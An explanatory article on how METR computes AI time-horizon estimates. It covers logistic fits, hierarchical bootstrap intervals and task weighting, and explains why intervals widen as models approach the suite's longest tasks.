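# Statistical uncertainty and suite ceilings in AI time-horizon estimates

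## How a time horizon is computed from pass and fail results

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI systems can do without human help. Since March 2025, it has published time horizons for many notable new models. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates that an AI agent has a 50% chance of success. An agent is a language model together with a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and see the results. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent takes. The 80% time horizon is the same quantity for an 80% success rate, and it is always shorter.

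When METR plots these figures against the models' release dates, the points rise roughly exponentially, and the New York Times has compared the chart to Moore's law. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the comparison is limited, because nobody can measure a time horizon directly. Each point on the chart is a statistical estimate, and a different calculation on the same results can give a different estimate.

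### Why human time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method because a score on a single benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, can't measure the gap between models of very different ability. A benchmark that is hard enough for this year's models is too hard for those of five years ago, and every new model gets full marks on one that suits the older models. In the paper's results, GPT-3 (2020) passed 65% of the shortest tasks and none of the longer software tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) passed all of the shortest tasks and 58% of the longer ones.

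Psychologists who design exams commonly use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The ability scores are in units that have no meaning outside the exam, and one person's score can depend on who else took it. Kwa and colleagues instead fixed each task's difficulty beforehand as the logarithm of the time it takes a human. This leaves only the agent's ability to estimate, and the result is in minutes or hours. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two minutes counts the same as going from one hour to two hours.

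The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. On METR's tasks this holds quite well on average. The time people took accounted for about four fifths of the variation in tasks' average success rates across all the models. It may not hold elsewhere. A January note on the method's limits (METR, 2026) mentions SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and the models' success. The note's author does not know why.

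### The tasks and the people who were timed

The tasks come from three sources. HCAST contains problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench contains open-ended machine-learning research problems, such as repairing a language model whose word embeddings have been scrambled. SWAA (software atomic actions) contains single steps that take a person seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely holds a password. METR wrote the SWAA tasks because the shortest HCAST tasks take a person about a minute, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not do even those.

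The first suite, TH1.0, had 170 tasks. The second, TH1.1, came out in January 2026 with 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. METR (2026), in a March research note on modelling choices, gives the breakdown of TH1.1:

| Source | Human time per task | Tasks in TH1.0 | Tasks in TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | about 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | about 1 minute to 30 hours at most | 97 | 157 |
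| RE-Bench | 8 hours | 7 | 5 |
| All | 1 second to 30 hours at most | 170 | 228 |

A third version, TH2, followed in November 2026. It adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This section describes the method used for the first two suites.

In examples from Kwa and colleagues, spotting the shell script among four file names takes about three seconds, and looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, using only examples as a guide, takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor takes eight hours.

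To get these times, METR paid professionals to do the tasks. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they averaged about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, with the same instructions, and earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. METR recorded their screens to catch cheating. The SWAA tasks needed finer timing than that set-up allowed, so METR's own staff did them in a purpose-built web app. In total, the first suite took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work.

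METR then drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the n successful times, which is the nth root of their product. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because human times spread out evenly on a logarithmic scale, with a few very slow attempts, and because it predicted the agents' results better. METR estimated in a January note that ordinary averages would lengthen the task times by about 25%. Tasks in TH1.1 typically had about four attempts each, and METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no usable times.

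RE-Bench is an exception because its problems have no defined endpoint. Each person had eight hours to score as high as possible, so the human time is eight hours for every problem, and the human scores set the pass mark.

### From scores to a curve

Each agent attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task. METR now launches six, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new estimates. That comes to more than a thousand runs per model.

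Every run counts as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes, but where a program gives partial credit, METR sets a threshold for passing. On HCAST, the threshold is the target score that the human testers were aiming for. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours on the task. When Kwa and colleagues kept the partial credit instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly two hours, compared with a little under one hour with pass and fail. They preferred pass and fail because averaging a score of 50% on a task is easier than matching human performance in 50% of runs.

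The result for one agent is a cloud of points: for each task, a human time and a fraction of runs that passed. METR fits an S-shaped curve through the cloud, the logistic curve:

success chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time of the task, h is the 50% horizon, b is the slope, ln is the natural logarithm and exp is its inverse. When a task's human time equals h, the two logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and the chance of passing is one half. Reading off the horizon therefore means finding the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

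The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal (h/t) raised to the power b. If b is 1, doubling a task's length halves the odds. If b is 0.6, doubling the length cuts the odds by only about a third, so the curve is shallower.

METR knows t for every task and estimates h and b by maximum likelihood, choosing the pair of values that makes the observed passes and fails most probable. It fits each agent separately, so the result for one model does not depend on any other. It then repeats the fit many times on randomly redrawn data to put an interval around h.

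Before the fit, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. Some families hold a single task and others as many as 20, and an agent that can make a small crossword can probably make a slightly larger one too. Without the weights, a family of 20 would count as 20 separate pieces of evidence when it is closer to a few. Each task in a family of 16 gets a weight of a quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The square root is a compromise between counting every task fully and counting every family once. According to METR, removing the weights moves the horizons by less than 10%.

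### What the slope does

The same curve yields a horizon for any success rate p. At that rate the odds are p/(1 − p), and solving for the human time gives

horizon at success rate p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b)

The horizon at success rate p is h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. The fraction in brackets is 1 at p = 0.5 and 1/4 at p = 0.8. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 therefore has an 80% horizon of 120 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) minutes, or about 12 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon.

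Now change the slope and leave the rest alone, and then halve the 50% horizon as well:

| 50% horizon | Slope | 80% horizon | 20% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.6 | 12 minutes | 20 hours |
| 2 hours | 1.0 | 30 minutes | 8 hours |
| 1 hour | 1.0 | 15 minutes | 4 hours |

The agent in the first row has a 50% horizon, the usual headline figure, twice as long as that of the agent in the last row, but its 80% horizon is slightly shorter. Somebody who wants work done without checking every result would prefer the last agent, while somebody who wants to know whether a 20-hour task is ever within reach would look at the first. The 50% horizon alone doesn't show this difference, so the slope matters as much as the crossing point.

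These slopes are realistic. Kwa and colleagues found 50% horizons four to six times as long as 80% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that METR measured in February 2026, the March note gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes. This tenfold gap corresponds to a slope of about 0.6.

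The fitted curve has only two parameters, so a single slope describes performance on both short and long tasks. The 80% horizon therefore depends partly on how the agent does on long tasks. Suppose a new model does better than its predecessor on very long tasks and equally well on short ones. The best-fitting curve becomes shallower, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not become worse at any tasks. METR acknowledges this in its January note, but kept the simple curve partly because the suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

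The same shortage of tasks rules out horizons at very high success rates, which a cautious employer would most want to see. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could reach 99%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

### What a two-hour horizon means

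A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. The most common misreading is that the agent can work alone for two hours. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they need fewer steps.

A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent can do half of all two-hour jobs. The tasks are software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, and METR's January note reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on seeing the screen. Each task also comes with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. The people timed on the tasks started without prior context, which can make a large difference. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. The fair comparison for a two-hour horizon is therefore two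 hours of work by a freelancer or a new hire.

In METR's usage, a long task is one whose later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, such as debugging a complicated system. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour.

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could describe an agent that always solves half of them and never solves the other half, or one that has an even chance on each. The formal definition that Nguyen and Fithian give allows both, since it uses only the average success rate over tasks of the same human time. METR's web page gives results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 whose horizon on the first suite was about 2 hours 17 minutes, that fall between the two. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of the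 tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Trying again therefore often won't help a user, because if the agent has failed a task of this length once, there is a good chance that it always will. Extra runs are also a poor substitute for extra tasks when estimating the horizon. Six runs of a task that GPT-5 always passes give little more information than one run would, and the estimate depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite.

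## What the published intervals measure and why they are wide

METR chose 228 tasks for TH1.1. If it had chosen 228 others of the same kind, the same model would have had a somewhat different horizon. The 95% interval that METR publishes with a horizon estimates how much the horizon would vary across such suites. Writing hundreds of alternative suites would be impractical, so METR uses the bootstrap, a statistical method that makes imitation suites out of the tasks it already has.

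### Redrawing the suite

METR lays out the procedure in its March note. For one model, a single round goes like this:

1. Draw task families at random, as many as the suite contains, and put each one back after drawing it. Some families come up two or three times and others not at all.
2. Inside each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Inside each drawn task, draw runs in the same way.
4. Recompute the weights, because the make-up of the families has changed.
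5. Fit the curve again and write down where it crosses 50%.

Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The 95% interval is the range of the resulting horizons, excluding the lowest 250 and the highest 250. According to METR's January note, reproducing the whole analysis takes about 300,000 curve fits, most of them for the intervals.

The hierarchical bootstrap resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task. An agent that fails one task in a family will probably fail the others, so resamples have to add or drop whole families at a time. TH1.1 has 79 families, and any given one is missing from about 37% of resamples. If METR instead resampled the thousand-odd runs individually, nearly every task would appear in every resample. The horizon would barely change between resamples, and the interval would be far too narrow, because repeated runs of one task add little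 information.

### Two redraws by hand

Suppose a suite has six tasks in three families. Each family has a task that takes people one hour and another that takes them 16 hours, and the agent attempts each task four times.

| Family | Passes on the 1-hour task | Passes on the 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Debugging | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Machine learning | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

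With only two task lengths, the logistic curve passes exactly through the average pass rate at each length, so it can be fitted by hand. The average pass rates are 75% at one hour and 25% at 16 hours, so the odds of success are 3 and 1/3. The odds reach 1 halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, at four hours. The slope is about 0.8, which is realistic for METR's data.

Now redraw. Say the three family draws give puzzles, puzzles and debugging. To keep things short, assume that each task draw returns both tasks of the family. Assume also that the run draws change a single result: in one of the two copies of puzzles, the 16-hour task now has three passes instead of two. Puzzles has four entries, so if the two copies count as one large family, each entry gets a weight of 1/√4, or 0.5. The two debugging entries get 1/√2, or 0.71. The weighted pass rates are

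at 1 hour: (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.71 × 0.75) / 1.71 = 90%

at 16 hours: (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.71 × 0.25) / 1.71 = 47%

The log odds are 2.16 at one hour and −0.12 at 16 hours. The curve crosses zero 95% of the way between those lengths on a logarithmic scale, which puts the horizon at 13.8 hours.

Another redraw might contain the machine-learning family twice and the debugging family once, with one fewer pass in one copy of the one-hour machine-learning task. The same arithmetic gives pass rates of 53% and 10%, and a horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes.

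Twenty-four runs by one agent have produced horizons of 70 minutes, four hours and almost 14 hours, mostly because different task families were drawn. Neither redraw is unusual, since 15 of the 27 possible family draws leave out the machine-learning tasks, the puzzles or both.

### Why 228 tasks is a small number

METR's suite has many more than six tasks, but most of them have little effect on the estimate for any one model. For example, an agent with a horizon of several hours will almost certainly pass a task that takes a person ten seconds, so passing it barely changes the estimate. The estimate depends mostly on tasks that the agent could plausibly pass or fail.

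A rough formula shows how many of those a precise horizon needs. Take n independent tasks whose human time is close to the horizon, so that each has about an even chance, and suppose the slope b is known. The share of tasks the agent passes then has a standard error of √(½ × ½ / n), which is 1/(2√n). To turn an error in the pass rate into an error in the logarithm of the horizon, divide by the steepness of the curve where it crosses 50%. For the logistic curve, that steepness is b/4. Therefore

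standard error of ln h ≈ (1/(2√n)) / (b/4) = 2/(b√n)

A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side of ln h. On the horizon itself, that means dividing and multiplying by exp(3.92/(b√n)).

| Independent tasks near the horizon | Factor each way, slope 0.6 | Factor each way, slope 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 120 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 480 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a slope of roughly 0.6, while 0.87 is more typical of older models. The 0.87 comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the original suite. That paper measures the slope per doubling of task length, and dividing by ln 2 gives 0.87 on the scale of the formula. A shallower slope makes the horizon harder to estimate precisely, because when success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small error in the pass rate moves the crossing point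 a long way.

Quadrupling the number of tasks only halves the width of the interval on the logarithmic scale. With a slope of 0.6, estimating the horizon to within 30% would take nearly 500 tasks of about the right length.

Tasks further from the horizon still provide information about it, in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of passing. This product is largest when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. For an agent with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.87, a half-hour task provides about half as much information as a four-hour task, a four-minute task about a tenth, and a ten-second task less than 1%. The 66 SWAA tasks make up more than a quarter of TH1.1, and METR needs them for early models such as GPT-2, but together they provide only about half as much information about this agent's horizon as one four-hour task.

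The formula is optimistic in one respect. METR doesn't know the slope and has to estimate it from the same runs. The variance of ln h is then approximately

(1/b²) × (1/W + (ln h − m)²/S)

Here W is the sum of p(1 − p) over the tasks, m is the average of ln t weighted by p(1 − p), and S is the sum of squared distances of ln t from m, with the same weights. The first term is the same as before. The second is zero when the informative tasks lie evenly on both sides of the horizon, and it grows as the horizon moves beyond most of them. METR then partly extrapolates from shorter tasks, so any error in the slope affects the horizon estimate.

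### What METR has published

The table shows how the intervals have changed across three Anthropic models. METR added Claude Opus 4.1 to its chart in August 2025. METR's January note gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives those for Claude Opus 4.6, after METR corrected a mistake in the fit. The last two columns give the distance from the estimate to each end of the interval, as a factor.

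| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Factor down | Factor up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | TH1.0 | 1 h 45 min | 50 min to 3 h 15 min | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.0 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 2.3 | 5.5 |

Thomas Kwa, who wrote the January note and was a main author of the original paper, writes that the intervals have historically been about a factor of two each way, as with Opus 4.1, and that they got worse with Opus 4.5. He says he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is three and a half hours or six and a half. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. She notes that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that the times humans need for the long ones are more often guesses.

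The interval for Opus 4.6 extends a factor of 3.5 each way on average. By the rough formula, with a slope of 0.6, METR would get the same precision from about 27 unrelated tasks of exactly the right length. According to METR (2026), TH1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1.0. The 27 and 31 are close partly by luck, since one-hour tasks also add some information and tasks in the same family add less than unrelated tasks would. But the comparison gives a fair picture of how few tasks in the suite help much in estimating a strong model's horizon.

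Horizons on TH2 are longer still. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but gives no interval. Press reports usually give a horizon as a single number.

### Why the upper side is longer

The intervals are lopsided partly because they are given in hours rather than on a logarithmic scale. The interval for Opus 4.1 runs from 55 minutes below the estimate to 90 minutes above it, but the two sides are about equal as factors. Errors in a horizon are multiplicative, so an interval that is even on a logarithmic scale always extends further above the estimate than below it in hours.

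For the two later models, the upper side is longer even as a factor. The toy suite shows why. Hold the pass rate on the one-hour tasks at 90% and change only the pass rate on the 16-hour tasks:

| Pass rate at 16 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4 hours |
| 30% | 7.4 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 70% | 91 hours |

Each row adds 20 percentage points, but the horizon grows first by a factor of 1.9, then 2.2, and then almost 6. A better result on the long tasks moves the crossing point to the right and also flattens the curve, so the curve reaches 50% at an even longer task length. Once the crossing point lies past the longest tasks, no data constrain it.

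The data support the lower bound better than the upper bound. A redraw would produce a two-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 only if it contained many failures on tasks of about an hour, and the model failed too few of those for that to happen often. A redraw can produce a 60-hour horizon just by omitting a few of the long tasks the model failed and repeating a few it passed, which happens regularly because the suite has so few long task families. The upper bound of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends more on the shape of the curve than on anything METR saw the model do.

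### How much a few tasks can move a horizon

In late 2025, one critic of the chart counted 14 tasks in TH1.0 that take people between one and four hours, the range in which that year's leading models were competing. Those tasks largely determined whether one company's model appeared to be ahead of another's.

In the critic's best example, METR estimated a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the model passed about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours. That pass rate alone might suggest a horizon of more than an hour and a half, but the model passed none of the six tasks in the next group, which took two to four hours. A smooth curve with a single slope can't stay at 60% and then drop to zero, so the fit runs below the results for the first group and above those for the second. Most of the six tasks were cybersecurity contests, and the critic suspected that Anthropic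 had been cautious about training its model to hack. If so, the 59 minutes partly reflects a policy on one skill and is a weaker measure of performance on long tasks in general.

The critic also argued that a developer could raise its horizon deliberately or unintentionally. HCAST's public documentation describes the subject of each task. A company could buy or generate training examples on the same subjects, mostly machine learning and hacking contests, and passing one or two more tasks would noticeably raise its measured horizon. The critic did not claim that any company was targeting METR's chart. Developers want models to have these skills anyway, so the chart measures the skills they are working hardest on.

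If an agent goes from always failing a task to always passing it, the pass rate among the n tasks near the horizon rises by 1/n. Dividing by the steepness b/4 gives an increase in ln h of 4/(bn). With a slope b of 0.87 and 30 tasks, the horizon becomes about 17% longer. With only 14 tasks, the increase would be almost 40%, though in practice it's lower because tasks just outside the range also count. These figures support the advice in METR's January note that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

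METR's March note shows the effect on a real model. The public can see 34 of METR's 228 tasks, including all five RE-Bench problems. When METR excluded these 34 tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench. On four of the five problems, Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed 86% on one and 100% on the other three.

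Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench material. The model does seem especially good at this type of problem, where the agent has to improve a score step by step. METR thinks a handful of tasks can have a large effect on a horizon. Both 12 hours and 7 hours lie inside the published interval, which is some evidence that the interval is about as wide as it should be.

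### The case for reading the chart anyway

People who defend the chart argue that the intervals look narrower on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for something that grows exponentially. METR's estimates rose by more than 14 doublings between GPT-2, at two seconds, and Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and the newest models have longer horizons still. The interval for Opus 4.1 covers about two doublings and the one for Opus 4.6 about three and a half, which is narrow enough to distinguish both models from those of 2022.

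This is right about the long-term trend, but it does little to help compare this spring's model with last autumn's. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months. At that pace, an interval three and a half doublings wide covers about two years of progress.

The other point, that models share their errors, is stronger. If a suite contains unusually easy four-hour tasks, every model that METR tests on it will look better than it should, and the ranking may hardly change. Kwa and colleagues checked whether models find the same tasks hard and found that the correlation between two models' success rates across tasks averaged about 0.7. Much of that only reflects that all models do worse on longer tasks, so they also compared how far each model's success rate on each task was above or below the rate its own curve predicted. These differences had a correlation of about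 0.38.

That number allows a rough estimate of how much sharing reduces the error in a comparison. If two horizons each have a standard error s in ln h, and their errors have a correlation r, the difference between them has a standard error of s√(2(1 − r)). This is 1.41s if the errors are independent and 1.11s, about a fifth less, if the correlation is 0.38. If the surprises are a fair guide to the errors in the horizons, a comparison between two models is more precise than their separate intervals suggest, but still slightly less precise than a single horizon. In the January note, Kwa describes the errors for comparisons as "a bit smaller".

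The published intervals can't show this reduction in uncertainty, because METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model. A proper comparison of two models would apply every redraw to both, record the ratio of their horizons each time, and take the middle 95% of the ratios. METR may therefore be able to tell two models apart even when their published intervals overlap. The intervals for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 overlap between 1 hour 49 minutes and 3 hours 15 minutes, though the estimates differ by a factor of almost three and both come from TH1.0. Even without the reduction, the interval for Opus 4.6 lies entirely above the one for Opus 4.1, a model only six months older.

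Models share errors that come from features that make a task hard for all of them, but not errors that come from one model's particular strengths and tendencies, as with Opus 4.6's results on RE-Bench. The more companies train for particular kinds of work, the less their models' errors will have in common.

### What the interval leaves out

Every redraw uses the same type of curve, the same human times and the same pool of tasks. If one of these is wrong, all 10,000 horizons can shift together without widening the interval.

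Of the three concerns, the choice of curve matters least for the newest models. METR tried other reasonable curves and got 50% horizons up to 35% shorter for recent models, which still fall inside the intervals. Nguyen and Fithian let the curve bend and found that the estimates for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's intervals. Most of those models are old, and few people now care about their exact horizons, but the result shows that the true value can lie outside a 95% interval for reasons unrelated to sampling.

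METR's bootstrap resamples tasks but treats the human time for each task as exact. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included the uncertainty in these times, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals became only 14% wider, because random errors in the times of individual tasks mostly cancel out. Errors in the same direction on all tasks don't cancel. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as one person commonly differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The same factor separates the estimate for Opus 4.6 from the lower end of its interval.

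The interval also applies only to work like that in the suite, because a redraw can't produce a kind of task that METR never wrote. To estimate how far the suite is from ordinary work, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. A task scored a point if, for instance, the agent had to coordinate with others in real time, couldn't undo its mistakes, or had no way to check its answer. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For tasks of a given length, each extra point lowered the models' success rates by about 8%. This may exaggerate the effect, because the raters picked features they expected to trouble AI, but a horizon for messy work would probably be shorter than the published one.

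METR's choice of tasks could also bias the result. In the January note, Kwa explains that METR, like most benchmark makers, mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. He sees a risk of bias in this, even though METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and machines. He also notes that companies train their models heavily on problems that a program can grade. All of METR's tasks are of this kind, so models have had much more practice at similar problems than at much of what people do at work.

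The interval does not indicate a model's horizon on work very different from the suite. Kwa's example is making coffee in the real world, where he puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes.

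## Models that approach the longest tasks in the suite

To find the task length at which a model passes half its runs, METR needs shorter tasks that the model mostly passes and longer ones that it mostly fails. Passes alone show only that the horizon is longer than the tasks tried so far. In TH1.1, the longest tasks take people about 30 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one of them, which is to repair the control program of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows a curved path quickly even when its wheels slip. As models improve, their horizons approach 30 hours and fewer tasks remain for them to fail. The suite ceiling is the point beyond which too few remain to tell strong models apart.

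On most benchmarks, this problem appears as a plateau. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. Scores can't rise much further because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. METR's estimates can instead keep rising while the intervals around them widen, so someone who looks only at the dots on the chart won't notice the growing uncertainty.

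### Where the tasks run out

The logistic formula gives Claude Opus 4.6's chance of success at any task length from its horizon of about 12 hours and slope of about 0.6. The table compares Opus 4.6 with a hypothetical model that has a two-hour horizon and the more typical slope of 0.87.

| Human time of the task | Two-hour horizon, slope 0.87 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 65% | 82% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 66% |
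| 12 hours | 17% | 50% |
| 30 hours (longest tasks) | 9% | 37% |
| 120 hours (no such tasks) | 3% | 20% |

Almost all of the drop in the weaker model's curve falls within the suite's range of task lengths, so METR can compare most of it with actual runs. Opus 4.6's curve is still at 37% at the end of that range, so it doesn't predict reliable failure at any length METR can test. It reaches 20% only at 120 hours, or three working weeks.

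Cotra reports that the suite behind this curve had 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. The five it never solved provide much of the evidence against a far longer horizon. Their lengths are also uncertain, because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more, counting those of exactly eight hours.

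The formula for the variance of ln h shows what the missing tasks cost. Suppose a suite has equally many tasks in every doubling of human time. The steepness of the logistic curve at any point is b × p(1 − p), so adding up p(1 − p) over all the tasks gives a total, W, that is proportional to how far the chance of success falls from one end of the suite to the other. A model that goes from near-certain success to near-certain failure yields the full amount. Opus 4.6 falls only to 37% and yields 63% of it. The informative tasks also lie mostly on one side of the horizon, so any error in the slope moves the estimate further. Combining the two effects gives:

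| Chance of success on the longest tasks | W, as a share of the full amount | Standard error of ln h, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| near 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 37% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.2 |
| 70% | 30% | 3.9 |

A model in the last row has a horizon well beyond the suite's longest tasks, about 80 hours if its slope is 0.87. These figures are optimistic for TH1.1, which has fewer tasks at the longest lengths.

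### Redraws that lose the failures

The bootstrap exaggerates the problem when a redraw leaves out long tasks that the model failed. In the toy suite, a model that passed 90% of its one-hour runs and 70% of its 16-hour runs had a horizon of 91 hours. If a redraw raises that 70% to 80%, the horizon becomes about 1,800 hours, close to a working year. At 90%, the curve is flat and never crosses 50%. Above 90%, the curve rises with task length, as if longer tasks were easier, and the formula returns a meaningless number.

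A rough estimate of how often this could happen to Opus 4.6 assumes that the five tasks it never solved belong to five different families. A redraw of the 79 families would then include these five an average of five times in total. About 0.6% of redraws would include none of them, and about 3.6% would include them at most once in total. Since METR discards only the highest 2.5% of horizons, the 66-hour figure probably comes from redraws in which nearly all of the model's consistent failures are missing.

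In December 2025, METR published an upper confidence limit of more than 20 hours for Opus 4.5's time horizon. It explained that the suite had too few long tasks to rule out such a figure, and that it would be surprised if the model's horizon were really that long.

The central estimate also becomes sensitive to small changes in the data. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that the estimate for Opus 4.6, which he recalled as 14 and a half hours, might have been eight or 20 hours if METR had added or removed one task. His figure seems to predate METR's March correction to its fitting procedure, which METR says lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. Even results on very short tasks can move the highest estimates, because the fitted curve uses one slope for both short and long tasks.

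### Why more runs do not help

Extra runs of the same tasks add little information, because a model tends to get the same result on a given task every time. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would be all passes or all failures, compared with 83% in METR's data.

By a standard formula, n runs of the same task carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent runs, where r is the correlation between any two runs. With r = 0.5, chosen only as an illustration, six runs are equivalent to about 1.7 independent runs, and a million runs to about two.

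Even if METR knew Opus 4.6's exact pass rate on each of the suite's 19 long tasks, it wouldn't know how the model would do on 19 other long tasks. Adding more tasks of 12 to 30 hours would help with that, but would provide no evidence about performance on tasks longer than 30 hours, where the curve is an assumption. Two models with identical results up to 30 hours would get the same horizon on TH1.1, even if one failed everything above 40 hours and the other kept succeeding.

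The assumption that AI difficulty keeps rising with human time in the same way past 30 hours could easily be wrong. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, although difficulty rises steadily with human time over most of the rest of the range. They see no reason in principle why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same trend. If there were another flat stretch above 30 hours, a model with a horizon near 30 hours might need only a small improvement to reach 100 hours.

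Adding long tasks to a suite reduces the uncertainty for a while. When METR added more long tasks in TH1.1, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR announced the new suite on 29 January 2026. On 20 February it added Opus 4.6 to its chart, and that model's upper limit was again several times its estimate.

### Why METR did not simply add longer tasks

In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called even the expanded suite "nearly saturated" and wrote that stronger models would require yet longer tasks. In April, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* called for longer tasks more forcefully. It reported that Opus 4.6 passed 98% of its runs on the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes and 94% on tasks that take between 16 minutes and about an hour, and concluded that the headline total of 228 tasks makes the suite sound far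 more informative than it is. It also criticized METR's chart for cutting off the top of the interval for Opus 4.6, so a reader couldn't see that the model might be a year ahead of the trend. The paper argued that METR could easily fix the problem by adding tasks of 16 hours to five days, since it had the money.

The critics were right about the shortage, as LawrenceC, a METR employee, conceded in a reply under the post. He wrote that Opus 4.6's real horizon was beyond what METR could accurately measure with TH1.1. He defended comparisons between models, since they are all tested on the same suite, and disagreed that money would solve the problem.

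METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee puts the cost of timing one person on a 160-hour task at $8,000 or more. Four attempts, the usual number in TH1.1, would cost $32,000 per task, assuming all four people succeed. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to quit their jobs to take part. Another commenter under the critics' post noted that even the incomplete set of human times for HCAST and RE-Bench had taken several researcher-years.

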